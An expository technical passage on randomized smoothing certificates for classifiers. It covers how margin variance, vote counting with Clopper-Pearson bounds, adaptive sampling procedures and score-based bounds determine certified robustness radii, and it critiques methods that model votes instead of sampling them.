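*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) points out that the full formula can also certify a prediction with less than half of the votes. If $c$ has 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 15%, the short formula certifies nothing, but the full formula gives a radius of 0.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The gain matters most at high noise levels, where the votes are spread over many classes.

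The short formula is simpler to use because the signs of the margins are enough to calculate $p_A$. Finding $p_B$ also requires recording which class the model predicted for each copy it did not classify as $c$, and then computing confidence bounds that hold for several vote shares at once. These bounds reduce the gain when there are many classes.

### When the margin is normally distributed

If the margin is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the vote probability is

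$$p_A = \Pr(m > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

Putting this into $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ cancels $\Phi$ against its inverse and leaves

$$R = \frac{\sigma\mu}{s}$$

The certified radius is the noise level multiplied by the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero. For a given mean margin and noise level, the radius is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the margin, which is the most direct link between prediction variance and certified robustness.

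Suppose that the margin variance in the example falls from 1 to 0.5. The standard deviation is then 0.71, so the mean lies 2.83 standard deviations above zero and the radius grows from 1.0 to 1.41. The vote probability rises only from 0.977 to 0.998, but the share of lost votes falls from 2.3% to 0.23%, and the radius depends on how rare the losses are. An increase from 98% to 99% of votes adds 0.14 to the radius, while an increase from 50% to 51%, near a tie, adds only 0.013.

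Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, derived the identity in terms of logits. They assume that the logits are jointly normal and take as the rival the class with the second-highest mean logit, here called $b$. The standard deviation of the lead is then

$$s = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[z_c] + \mathrm{Var}[z_b] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[z_c, z_b]}$$

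Because the rival is fixed, this version can overstate the vote probability and the radius. Zhen and colleagues used it only as a training target, where an approximation is good enough. They counted votes to calculate the certified radii they reported.

### The linear case, where the radius is exact

Let a two-class classifier return $c$ when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, and let this quantity be the margin. Adding noise to the input gives a margin that is exactly normal, with mean $\mu = w \cdot x + b$ and standard deviation $s = \sigma\|w\|_2$. The identity becomes

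$$R = \frac{\sigma\,(w \cdot x + b)}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2} = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2}$$

Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its predictions. Noisy copies of a point $x$ fall more often on the side of the decision boundary where $x$ lies, so the vote always agrees with the original classifier. For such a classifier, the certified radius equals the input-space margin, which is the straight-line distance from $x$ to the decision boundary.

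In the example, a standard deviation of 1 at $\sigma = 0.5$ means that $\|w\|_2 = 2$, so the margin of 2 corresponds to a distance of 2/2 = 1. Doubling the noise level to 1 doubles the standard deviation of the margin to 2. The vote probability drops from 0.977 to 0.841, but the radius is still 1. More noise can't increase the radius of a linear model, because the standard deviation of the margin grows in proportion to the noise level.

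For a deep network at low noise, the first-order formula from the previous section gives $\mu \approx m(x)$ and $s \approx \sigma\|\nabla m(x)\|_2$. The noise level cancels again:

$$R \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}$$

If the margin is assumed to keep falling at the rate it has at $x$, the certified radius is the distance at which the margin reaches zero. That distance does not depend on the noise level, so any real gain from a higher noise level must come from effects that this approximation leaves out, such as a margin that is steep at $x$ but varies less over longer distances.

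The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits $s$ to at most $\sigma L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. If the margin is normal, then

$$R = \frac{\sigma\mu}{s} \ge \frac{\mu}{L}$$

The right-hand side is the Lipschitz certificate with the mean margin under noise in place of the clean margin. The two sides are equal when the margin is linear. For a deep network, the measured standard deviation can be far below $\sigma L$, in which case smoothing certifies a larger radius than the Lipschitz constant does.

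### How far to trust the normal formula

Zhen and colleagues justify the normal assumption with the central limit theorem, because each value inside a wide network is a sum of many others, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. They checked it on an 18-layer network with ImageNet pictures by plotting samples of the noisy values in several layers against the normal distribution they had calculated. The fit looked reasonable, but the calculated spread was an upper limit that loosened with depth, from 5% above the sampled value in the first layer to 70% above it in the seventeenth.

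Zhen and colleagues also report that their method works less well at high noise and blame the normal assumption, but their evidence is weak. The method's average certified radius on ImageNet fell from 0.560 at $\sigma = 0.5$ to 0.519 at $\sigma = 1$, but on the same images the radius for the method of Cohen and colleagues, which doesn't assume normality, fell further, from 0.494 to 0.345. On Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the radius for Zhen and colleagues' method rose from 0.597 to 0.622. Horváth and colleagues provide a better reason for caution at high noise, since they directly observed that the mean logits moved away from their clean values.

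The two-peaked distributions from the previous section show that the error in the radius can be large and can go in either direction. In the first, 90% of the margins lie around 5 and 10% around −3. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the identity gives a radius of 0.86, but the true vote probability of 0.9 gives a radius of only 0.64. In the second, half of the margins lie around 8 and half around 1. The identity gives 0.64, but almost no margins are below zero, so the true vote probability gives 2.08.

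An overstated radius is the more serious error because it is a false guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* shows the risk on real networks. Its method runs the network once on the clean input and treats the network's internal features as linear near that input. This gives a normal distribution for the noisy logits, which also includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. The method replaces that distribution with one that is easier to sample, draws 100,000 sets of class probabilities, counts how often $c$ has the highest probability, and uses the count in the usual radius formula.

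The paper tests this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a noise level of 0.5. The network was trained without noisy images.

| Certified accuracy without noise training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes counted on noisy copies | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Votes drawn from the modeled distribution | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

The second row is hard to accept as a description of the network's real votes, although the paper presents it as stronger certified robustness. At radius 0, an image counts as certified if the correct class can be shown to win more than half of the votes. With 100,000 noisy copies, counting can miss a majority only if it exceeds half by less than about half a percentage point. The first row, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, is therefore close to the truth for this network.

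The most likely cause is the linear approximation. It centers the noisy logits on the clean ones, but an ordinary network's logits change greatly under strong noise. The paper bounds the error from replacing the normal distribution with the distribution it samples from. However, the proof assumes normal logits, so it doesn't cover the difference between the normal model and the network. The confidence bound also accounts for random error in sampling from the model, but not for error in the model itself.

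### Bounds that hold for any distribution

When the shape of the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality still gives a guarantee. If the mean is positive, the margin is zero or less with a probability of at most $s^2/\mu^2$, so

$$p_A \ge 1 - \frac{s^2}{\mu^2}$$

In the example, this guarantees a vote probability of only 0.75 and a radius of 0.34, about a third of the radius under the normal assumption.

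Horváth and colleagues use this inequality to explain why a lower variance helps, but they apply it separately to the lead over each rival and add up the failure probabilities:

$$p_A \ge 1 - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{s_k^2}{\mu_k^2}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lead over class $k$. The sum can make the bound useless when there are many classes. Suppose there are 999 rivals, and the lead over each has mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Each term is 0.01, but the total is 9.99, so the bound is negative. Applying the inequality to the log-probability margin avoids the sum, because the margin is measured against the strongest rival on each noisy copy.

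Chebyshev's inequality also counts deviations in both directions, although an unusually high margin does no harm. Cantelli's inequality counts only the low side. To derive it, choose any number $a \ge 0$. Whenever $m \le 0$, the quantity $(\mu - m + a)^2$ is at least $(\mu + a)^2$. Its average is $s^2 + a^2$, and a quantity that is never negative can't exceed a given level more often than its average divided by that level. Therefore

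$$\Pr(m \le 0) \le \frac{s^2 + a^2}{(\mu + a)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $a = s^2/\mu$, which gives

$$p_A \ge \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}$$

In the example this bound is 4/5 = 0.80, and the radius is 0.42. No better bound is possible from the mean and variance alone, because a margin that is 2.5 on 80% of the copies and zero on the other 20% also has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and $c$ strictly wins on only 80% of those copies.

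The table shows how the radius depends on the variance when the mean margin is 2 and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Margin variance | Radius if the margin is normal | Cantelli | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 | none |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Lower variance increases the guaranteed radius in every column, so reducing it helps even without the normal assumption, though the size of the benefit depends on that assumption. Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.25 adds 1.0 to the radius of a normal margin but only 0.36 to the Cantelli guarantee. Cantelli's bound gives a radius only when $s < \mu$, whereas a normal margin gives one whenever its mean is positive.

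These bounds explain the effect of variance, but they are a poor way to certify an input because they require the true mean and variance, and users have only estimates from a sample. The sample could miss a rare, extremely low margin, and because logits have no lower limit, that margin could change the true mean and variance by any amount. Each vote is either 0 or 1, so a reliable confidence bound can be computed from a sample of votes. The runs that produce the margins also produce the votes, so counting votes requires no extra runs, and it usually gives a much larger radius.

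### What the radius ignores

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the margin variance but not the radius, because no margin changes sign. The ratio $\mu/s$ also stays the same, but it gives the wrong radius if the margin distribution is far from normal.

Very different distributions can also give the same radius without being rescaled copies of each other. Each distribution in this table has 97.7% of its margins above zero, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ each gives a radius of 1.0.

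| Margin distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 1 |
| Normal | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 on 97.7% of copies, −0.1 on the rest | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
| 100 on 97.7% of copies, −1 on the rest | 97.7 | 227 |

The third network's confidence is always low, and the fourth's is nearly always extremely high. Their votes are identical, so the theorem gives them the same guarantee. The true distance to the nearest change of prediction may well differ between them, but the votes alone aren't enough to determine whether it does.

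A positive mean margin doesn't ensure that a class wins the vote. Suppose there are two classes, and the margin of $c$ is +10 on 40% of the noisy copies and −1 on the other 60%. The mean is $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$, and the standard deviation is 5.4. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the normal formula would give $c$ a vote probability of 0.74 and a radius of 0.32. But $c$ loses the vote by 40% to 60%, and the smoothed classifier returns the other class with a certified radius of 0.13.

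A classifier that averages softmax probabilities, as the early system of Lecuyer and colleagues did, would predict a different class. The probability of $c$ is almost 1 on the copies with a margin of +10 and 0.27 on those with a margin of −1. The average is 0.56, so $c$ wins. Multiplying every logit by three lowers the probability on the second group to 0.05 and the average to 0.43, so $c$ loses. As the multiplier grows, the averaged softmax approaches the hard vote, which Delattre and colleagues equivalently describe as a softmax whose temperature, the number that divides the logits, has gone to zero. Scaling the logits doesn't change a hard vote, but certificates based on averaged probabilities depend on that scale.

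## Certifying from a finite number of votes

The formula $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ requires the true vote probability $p_A$, but a user has only a count of votes. Using the observed share instead would overstate the radius about half of the time. For example, if all 100 noisy copies vote for $c$, the observed share is 1 and the radius is infinite. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that a certificate that ignores sampling error is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The standard remedy is to replace $p_A$ with a number that is very probably below it.

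### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. The user first chooses an error rate $\alpha$, the highest acceptable probability of a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001.

1. Run the base classifier on $n_0 = 100$ noisy copies and take the most common class as $c$.
2. Draw $n = 100{,}000$ new noise vectors, run the classifier on each new copy and count the votes $k$ for $c$.
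3. Calculate a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ from $k$ and $n$.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return $c$ with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 3 comes from Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. It excludes every value of $p_A$ so low that $k$ or more votes would be a very lucky result:

$$\underline{p_A} = \inf\big\{p : \Pr(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, p) \ge k) > \alpha\big\}$$

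Software computes this bound as the $\alpha$-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n - k + 1$. The bound holds for any network and any margin distribution, because the number of votes for a fixed class follows a binomial distribution when the votes are independent.

In the earlier example, $\sigma = 0.5$, the vote probability is 0.977 and the true radius is 1.0. If $c$ wins 977 of 1,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.958 and the certified radius is 0.87. The same share of 100,000 votes gives a certified radius of 0.99. A class needs at least 66 of 100 votes, 550 of 1,000 or about 50,490 of 100,000 to get any certified radius.

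### Why the votes that pick the class can't also measure it

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the class was chosen before the votes were counted. If two classes each have a 50% chance of winning any vote, the leader in a batch of ten copies will have 62% of the votes on average. This bias shrinks with larger batches but does not vanish. Choosing the winner after the count doubles the probability of a false certificate, because a lucky run by either class could produce one.

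Drawing fresh noise for step 2 removes the bias, and a wrong guess in step 1 doesn't weaken the guarantee. If $p_A$ is 0.6 and a single rival has the other 0.4, the rival leads after 100 copies about 2% of the time. The rival's vote probability is below one half, so step 4 will almost certainly abstain rather than issue a false certificate.

A single batch is also valid if the error rate is divided among all the classes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this to bound the shares of the winner and its rivals together. With 1,000 classes, each class gets an error rate of one in a million, and the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. A separate batch of 100 copies adds only 0.1% to the number of runs, so it is more efficient when the runner-up's share isn't needed. Separate batches are still usual. For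 example, *Double Down on Defense* (2026), on protecting image-matching software from evasion, draws independent samples for choosing the class and for certifying it.

### The ceiling that sampling imposes

The best possible result is that all $n$ votes go to $c$. The probability of this is $p_A^n$, so the bound excludes only values of $p_A$ with $p_A^n \le \alpha$. The certified radius is therefore at most

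$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

even if the network returns $c$ everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The table shows this ceiling in its last row. The other rows give the radius for lower vote probabilities when the observed share matches the true one.

| True $p_A$ | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes | 100,000 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.00σ | 0.09σ | 0.11σ | 0.13σ |
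| 0.8 | 0.70σ | 0.80σ | 0.83σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.977 | 1.73σ | 1.92σ | 1.97σ | 2.00σ |
| 0.999 | 2.36σ | 2.82σ | 3.00σ | 3.09σ |
| 1 | 2.46σ | 3.20σ | 3.81σ | no limit |

The ceiling on the certified radius rises very slowly with the number of votes. Cohen and colleagues give a rough figure of 100,000 votes for a radius of 4σ, but their formula requires about 218,000, and 5σ requires 24 million. Reducing the error rate $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling at 100,000 votes by only 0.17σ.

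The ceiling also explains a sudden drop in published results. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. The ceiling at this noise level is 0.5 × 3.81 = 1.91, so no image could have been certified at radius 2, however stable its prediction was. With $\sigma = 1$ the ceiling is 3.81, and the certified accuracy at radius 2 is 19%.

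For inputs with $p_A$ near 0.5, the network itself limits the certified radius. At a vote probability of 0.55, even unlimited votes would certify a radius of only 0.13σ. Extra votes can turn an abstention into a small radius, but only by estimating $p_A$ more precisely. In an example from Horváth and colleagues, using 50 times the original 1,000 noisy copies raised a single network's expected radius by just 28%.

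Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the Clopper-Pearson bound is looser than necessary. If $p_A$ is above $\alpha^{1/n}$, no count can produce a bound above $p_A$, so the error rate is zero rather than the permitted 0.1%. His version tightens the bound by drawing a random number $W$ between 0 and 1. After a unanimous vote, the bound becomes $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$, or 1 if $W$ is below $\alpha$. It is never lower than the original bound, and he proves that no valid interval for a vote probability is tighter.

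The typical gain is small. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the median ceiling rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. One in a thousand unanimous sets of votes also receives an infinite radius, whether or not the network's robustness justifies it. The guarantee allows for these cases, but it no longer holds if a user redraws $W$ until the radius looks good.

### Why a fitted normal curve gives a larger radius but no proof

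The recorded margins seem to allow a larger radius than counting votes can certify. Suppose that 1,000 margins are all positive, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Counting votes certifies a radius of 2.46σ. If the margin is normally distributed, the identity $R = \sigma\mu/s$ gives 5σ, which would take 24 million votes to certify by counting.

The extra radius comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. A radius of 5σ requires the margin to be negative on no more than one copy in 3.5 million, but the user has looked at only 1,000. The fit therefore extrapolates from the middle of the distribution to a tail with no data.

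Suppose that the margins follow that normal curve on 99.9% of the copies but lie around −3 on the remaining 0.1%, where the noise hides an important feature. The true vote probability is 0.999, which supports a radius of 3.09σ. A sample of 1,000 copies misses the low group 37% of the time, and the fitted curve then gives about 5σ. If the sample includes one low margin, the fit still gives about 4.8σ, because one value in a thousand hardly changes the mean or the standard deviation. More sampling doesn't correct this, because the fitted radius converges to about 4.8σ. The radius from the vote count remains valid and approaches 3.09σ as the sample grows.

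A test of normality can't make the method valid, because 1,000 draws are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in 3.5 million. Valid bounds that use the sample variance exist for scores with known upper and lower limits, but they don't extrapolate along a fitted curve.

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) assumes that the observed vote share, rather than the margin, is roughly normally distributed around its true value. This assumption is reasonable for large samples and gives a simple formula for how the radius depends on $n$. In the table above, 1,000 votes at $p_A = 0.8$ give 85% of the radius that 100,000 votes give, so small samples can be good enough.

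But the ordinary version of this approximation estimates the sampling error from the observed share, so after a unanimous vote the estimated error is zero, the lower bound is 1, and the radius is infinite. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques* warns that approximate intervals can overestimate the radius at extreme probabilities or with small samples. The approximation is useful for deciding how many samples to draw, but the certificate should use an exact bound.

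### Stopping as soon as the votes settle the question

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one consumer graphics card. Their separate procedure for prediction alone took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image when it used 100 copies, but it abstained on 12% of the images. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%.

Many certificates don't need 100,000 votes. Voráček gives the example of testing whether a class's vote probability exceeds 0.4 when the true value is 0.5. After 1,000 votes, the chance of a wrong answer is already about two in a billion. But a user can't keep checking the bound and stop once it is high enough, because the 0.1% error rate covers only one check, and each extra check raises the chance of stopping on a bound that is too high.

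Horváth and colleagues solve this with a procedure called CertifyAdp. The user sets a target radius $r$ in advance, so the question becomes whether $p_A$ is at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. After choosing the class as in CERTIFY, the procedure works through up to four stages with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. At each stage it does one of three things:

- It certifies $r$ if the lower bound on $p_A$ is high enough.
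- It gives up if an upper bound on $p_A$ shows that more votes would be very unlikely to help.
- It moves on to the next stage if neither bound settles the matter.

Four tests with an error rate of 0.001 each could together produce a false certificate with a probability of up to 0.004. To keep the total to at most 0.001, CertifyAdp uses an error rate of 0.00025 for each test. This Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests depend on each other. It slightly lowers the bound at every stage, so the last stage uses 120,000 copies to have the same ceiling as CERTIFY with 100,000.

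For example, let $r$ and $\sigma$ both be 0.25. The required vote probability is $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. If $c$ wins at least 96 of the first 100 votes, the procedure certifies the radius and stops. If $c$ wins 70 or fewer, it stops without certifying, provided the user accepts a 0.1% chance of abandoning an input that could have been certified. A result between 71 and 95 requires the second stage.

On CIFAR-10, this setting reduced the number of samples without lowering certified accuracy. With an ordinary noise-trained network, 75% of the attempts finished in the first stage and only 3% reached the last, and the average number of samples fell by a factor of 20. The factor was 34 for a network trained to give more consistent answers under noise, and 55, the largest saving, for an ensemble of ten such networks. The ensemble's running time fell by a factor of 67 because the experiment also skipped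 the last five networks whenever the first five agreed.

CertifyAdp reduces sampling less at larger radii. At $r = 0.75$ with the same noise level, the two single networks needed only five to six times fewer samples. The target is then 3σ, but even unanimous votes in the first two stages can't certify more than 1.4σ and 2.4σ, so those stages can reject an input but never certify it. CertifyAdp also returns only a yes or no for the chosen radius, so it can't replace CERTIFY when the user wants to know how large the certified radius is.

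Voráček's method removes the fixed stages. It uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with the stated probability, so the user can stop after any vote. One version models a gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if $p_A$ had some value $p$. In a fair game, the probability of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000 is at most 0.001, so if the gambler does this, the method rules out $p$. The bets don't depend on $p$, so the method can test every value on the same votes.

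| Average samples to decide on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertifyAdp | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Betting method | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) returns a radius for each input, as CERTIFY does, but varies the number of samples. As Voráček describes it, the method roughly estimates $p_A$, then chooses a sample size that should keep the loss of radius below a set limit. In timings from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, this method reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 109.9 seconds, while the betting method reduced it to 24.9 seconds.

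### Replacing the noisy runs with a model

The same paper, from April 2026, proposes avoiding the noisy runs with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method that produced the implausibly high vote shares in the previous section. It uses a single run on the clean image to model the logits under noise, then draws votes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Drawing 100,000 samples takes very little time because it doesn't involve the network. The method then applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to these modeled votes.

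The speed is real. On a data-center graphics card, the time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds. A Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, took 1.4 seconds with a small network, compared with 691 seconds for 100,000 noisy runs. The reported certified accuracy on ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$ is also higher than that of the sampling methods:

| Method | Noise training | Seconds per image | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
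|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | no | 123.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Counting votes | yes | 123.5 | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Betting method | yes | 24.9 | 56.4% | 45.6% | 34.2% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | no | 10.8 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The first and last rows describe networks trained without noise, and they contradict each other in the same way as the CIFAR-10 results.

The radius is guaranteed for the real smoothed classifier only if the modeled vote probability does not exceed the real one. That would follow if the features were linear over the full noise range, the logits were normal, and the Dirichlet distribution matched them closely. The paper's theorem covers only the Dirichlet match. It requires the logits to vary little under the noise, which is least likely at the high noise levels that large radii need. The theorem also contains a constant that the paper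 doesn't evaluate, so a user can't subtract the error from the vote probability.

Even a small mismatch would matter. The theorem uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A general inequality limits the error in any probability to the square root of half the divergence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 this way would require a divergence below 0.000002. The conversion also ignores correlations between logits, which can greatly change the variance of the margin.

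Another result suggests that the method does not track the real votes. When the network was trained on noisy images, the method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell modestly, but the share of images with a real, certifiable majority for the correct class rose from 8.4% to 63.4%. The paper explains the fall by saying that such training moves the logits away from the conditions under which the approximation is accurate.

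Laplace-Bridged Smoothing thus has the same flaw as the fitted normal curve and uses even less data, because it never runs the network on a noisy copy. A few hundred real noisy runs per image would be enough to reveal errors as large as those in the table. To certify a radius, the user still has to count real votes or use another test calibrated on real noisy runs. Some of these tests need only one margin per input.

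## Certificates that use the size of the scores

A vote uses only the sign of each margin, but several certificates also use its size. Some prove that the label stays the same, and others prove that the average confidence or the median margin stays above a chosen level. They do not all certify the same classifier. A system that averages softmax scores can return a different label from one that counts votes, so a certificate for one doesn't apply to the other.

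### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

The simplest of these certificates needs no noise at all. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved in 2018 that a network's label cannot change within the radius

$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where $m(x)$ is the log-probability margin on the clean input and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of logits. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the margin is a difference between two entries of that vector. If the vector moves by a length $d$, the worst move lowers the winner's logit by $d/\sqrt{2}$ and raises the rival's by the same amount, which reduces the lead by $\sqrt{2}\,d$.

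The photograph from the earlier sections has a margin of 2, and its three logits together have a Lipschitz constant of 10.1. The formula therefore certifies a radius of 0.14, less than half of the true input-space margin of 0.3. Using the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself, which is 10, gives a radius of 2/10 = 0.2. Treating each rival separately, as in the first section, gives the exact radius of 0.3.

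This certificate takes a single run of the network, holds with certainty, and applies to the ordinary classifier. Tripling every logit triples both $m(x)$ and $L$, so the radius doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The certificate's weakness is that $L$ has to cover the steepest place anywhere in the input space. Delattre and colleagues note that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard for common networks, meaning that no known method is fast on large ones. In practice people use networks built to have a small $L$, which tend to be less accurate.

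### Averaging softmax scores

Let $h$ be the softmax score of class $c$ on one noisy copy of the input, and let $\bar h$ be its average over the noise. A classifier that returns the class with the highest average score returns $c$ whenever $\bar h$ is above one half, because the scores of all classes add up to one. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) study how far an attacker can lower this average in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*.

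If we know only $\bar h$, the worst case is a network that gives $c$ a score of 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere. This is also the worst case for votes, so the radius has the same formula, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\bar h)$, with $\bar h$ in place of the vote probability. Kumar and colleagues call this the naive bound because it does not use the distribution of the scores. For example, if every noisy copy has a score of exactly 0.55, no small shift of the noise can lower the average much, but the naive radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is only 0.06.

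Their improved bound treats every possible threshold $s$ as a separate vote. The share of copies that score at least $s$ can fall only as fast as a vote share can, and adding up the thresholds gives the average score. After a perturbation of length $r$, the average is therefore at least

$$\int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr(h \ge s)\big) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) ds$$

In an example with two classes and $\sigma = 0.5$, $c$ scores 0.9 on 80% of the copies and 0.4 on the other 20%, for an average of 0.8. The score is never below 0.4, so moving the input can reduce only the share of copies that score the extra 0.5. At distance $r$, the average is therefore at least $0.4 + 0.5\,\Phi(0.84 - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half up to $r = 0.84$. The naive radius is 0.42, and counting votes also gives 0.42, because $c$ wins 80% of them.

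The same calculation works for thresholds other than one half. In this example, the average score stays above 0.7 within a distance of 0.29. This lower bound on the score is the certified confidence that the paper's title refers to, and it can't be computed from a vote count. Kumar and colleagues found very little correlation between softmax scores and certified radii for the networks of Cohen and colleagues. Many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii, although scores also tend to be lower when 1,000 classes share the total.

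A distribution of scores estimated from a finite sample needs a confidence bound that holds at every threshold at once. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between the observed and true distributions. With 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.0062. Up to 0.62% of the copies might therefore score zero, and an attacker could make those copies much more common. In the example, allowing for this lowers the certified radius from 0.84 to 0.67.

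The loss is larger for the network that always scores 0.55. Its certified radius would be infinite with unlimited samples but is only 0.58 with 100,000 copies. Those copies all vote for $c$, and counting the votes certifies a radius of 1.91. Score-based certificates are most useful when $c$ narrowly loses on some copies, because those copies still contribute to its average score but add no votes for it.

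Kumar and colleagues also certify the average difference between the softmax score of $c$ and that of its strongest rival on each copy. If this average is positive, $c$ has the highest average score, even if that score is below one half. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this version certified slightly more predictions than requiring an average score above one half. On both datasets, the bounds using the whole distribution clearly beat the naive ones.

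### Using only the mean and the variance of the scores

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) uses only the mean $\bar h$ and variance $\tau^2$ of the scores instead of their whole distribution. It finds the lowest average score that any function with this mean and variance could have after the attack.

A short way to reach the same bound starts from the density ratio $\lambda$, which is the probability density of a noisy copy after the attack divided by its density before. The attack changes the mean score by the average of $(h - \bar h)(\lambda - 1)$ over the original noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is no larger than the standard deviation of $h$ times the standard deviation of $\lambda$. For Gaussian noise, the variance of $\lambda$ is $\exp(r^2/\sigma^2) - 1$, so the new average is at least

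$$\bar h - \tau\sqrt{\exp(r^2/\sigma^2) - 1}$$

Requiring this to exceed one half gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{(\bar h - \tfrac12)^2}{\tau^2}\right)}$$

The theorem as printed in the paper lacks the square on $\bar h - \frac12$, but the proof includes it.

A low variance can give a large certified radius even when the mean is modest. With $\bar h = 0.55$, a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.90. With the largest variance possible for that mean, it would be 0.05. When the mean is less than one standard deviation above one half, the formula is close to $\sigma(\bar h - \frac12)/\tau$, which has the same form as the identity $\sigma\mu/s$ for a normal margin. For larger values of $(\bar h - \frac12)/\tau$, the radius grows much more slowly because of the logarithm in the formula.

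The next table compares the certificates at $\sigma = 0.5$ with two classes and unlimited samples.

| What the certificate uses | Score 0.9 on 80% of copies, 0.4 on 20% | Normal scores, mean 0.55, standard deviation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Mean and variance | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Whole distribution of scores | 0.84 | 2.50 |
| Share of votes | 0.42 | 2.50 |

The last row certifies the classifier that counts votes, and the others certify the one that averages scores. Schuchardt and colleagues made a similar comparison, using the highest variance that each mean score allows. Counting votes gave larger radii when nearly all copies were classified correctly, even if not confidently. The variance-based certificate gave larger radii when more copies were misclassified but the correct ones had high scores.

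Schuchardt and colleagues designed the certificate for binary data, such as lists of which words a document contains, where the noise flips each bit with some probability $\theta$. Their method uses different flip probabilities for different parts of the input, and the running time of earlier certificates grows exponentially with the number of different probabilities. In the new certificate, every bit that an attacker flips simply uses up part of a budget:

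$$\text{cost per bit} = \ln\!\left(\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{\theta} + \frac{\theta^2}{1-\theta}\right), \qquad \text{budget} = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{(\bar h - \tfrac12)^2}{\tau^2}\right)$$

With $\theta = 0.3$, each flipped bit uses 0.57 of the budget. A mean score of 0.8 with a variance of 0.04 gives a budget of 1.18, enough to guarantee the prediction against two flipped bits. Lowering the variance to 0.01 raises the budget to 2.30 and the guarantee to four bits.

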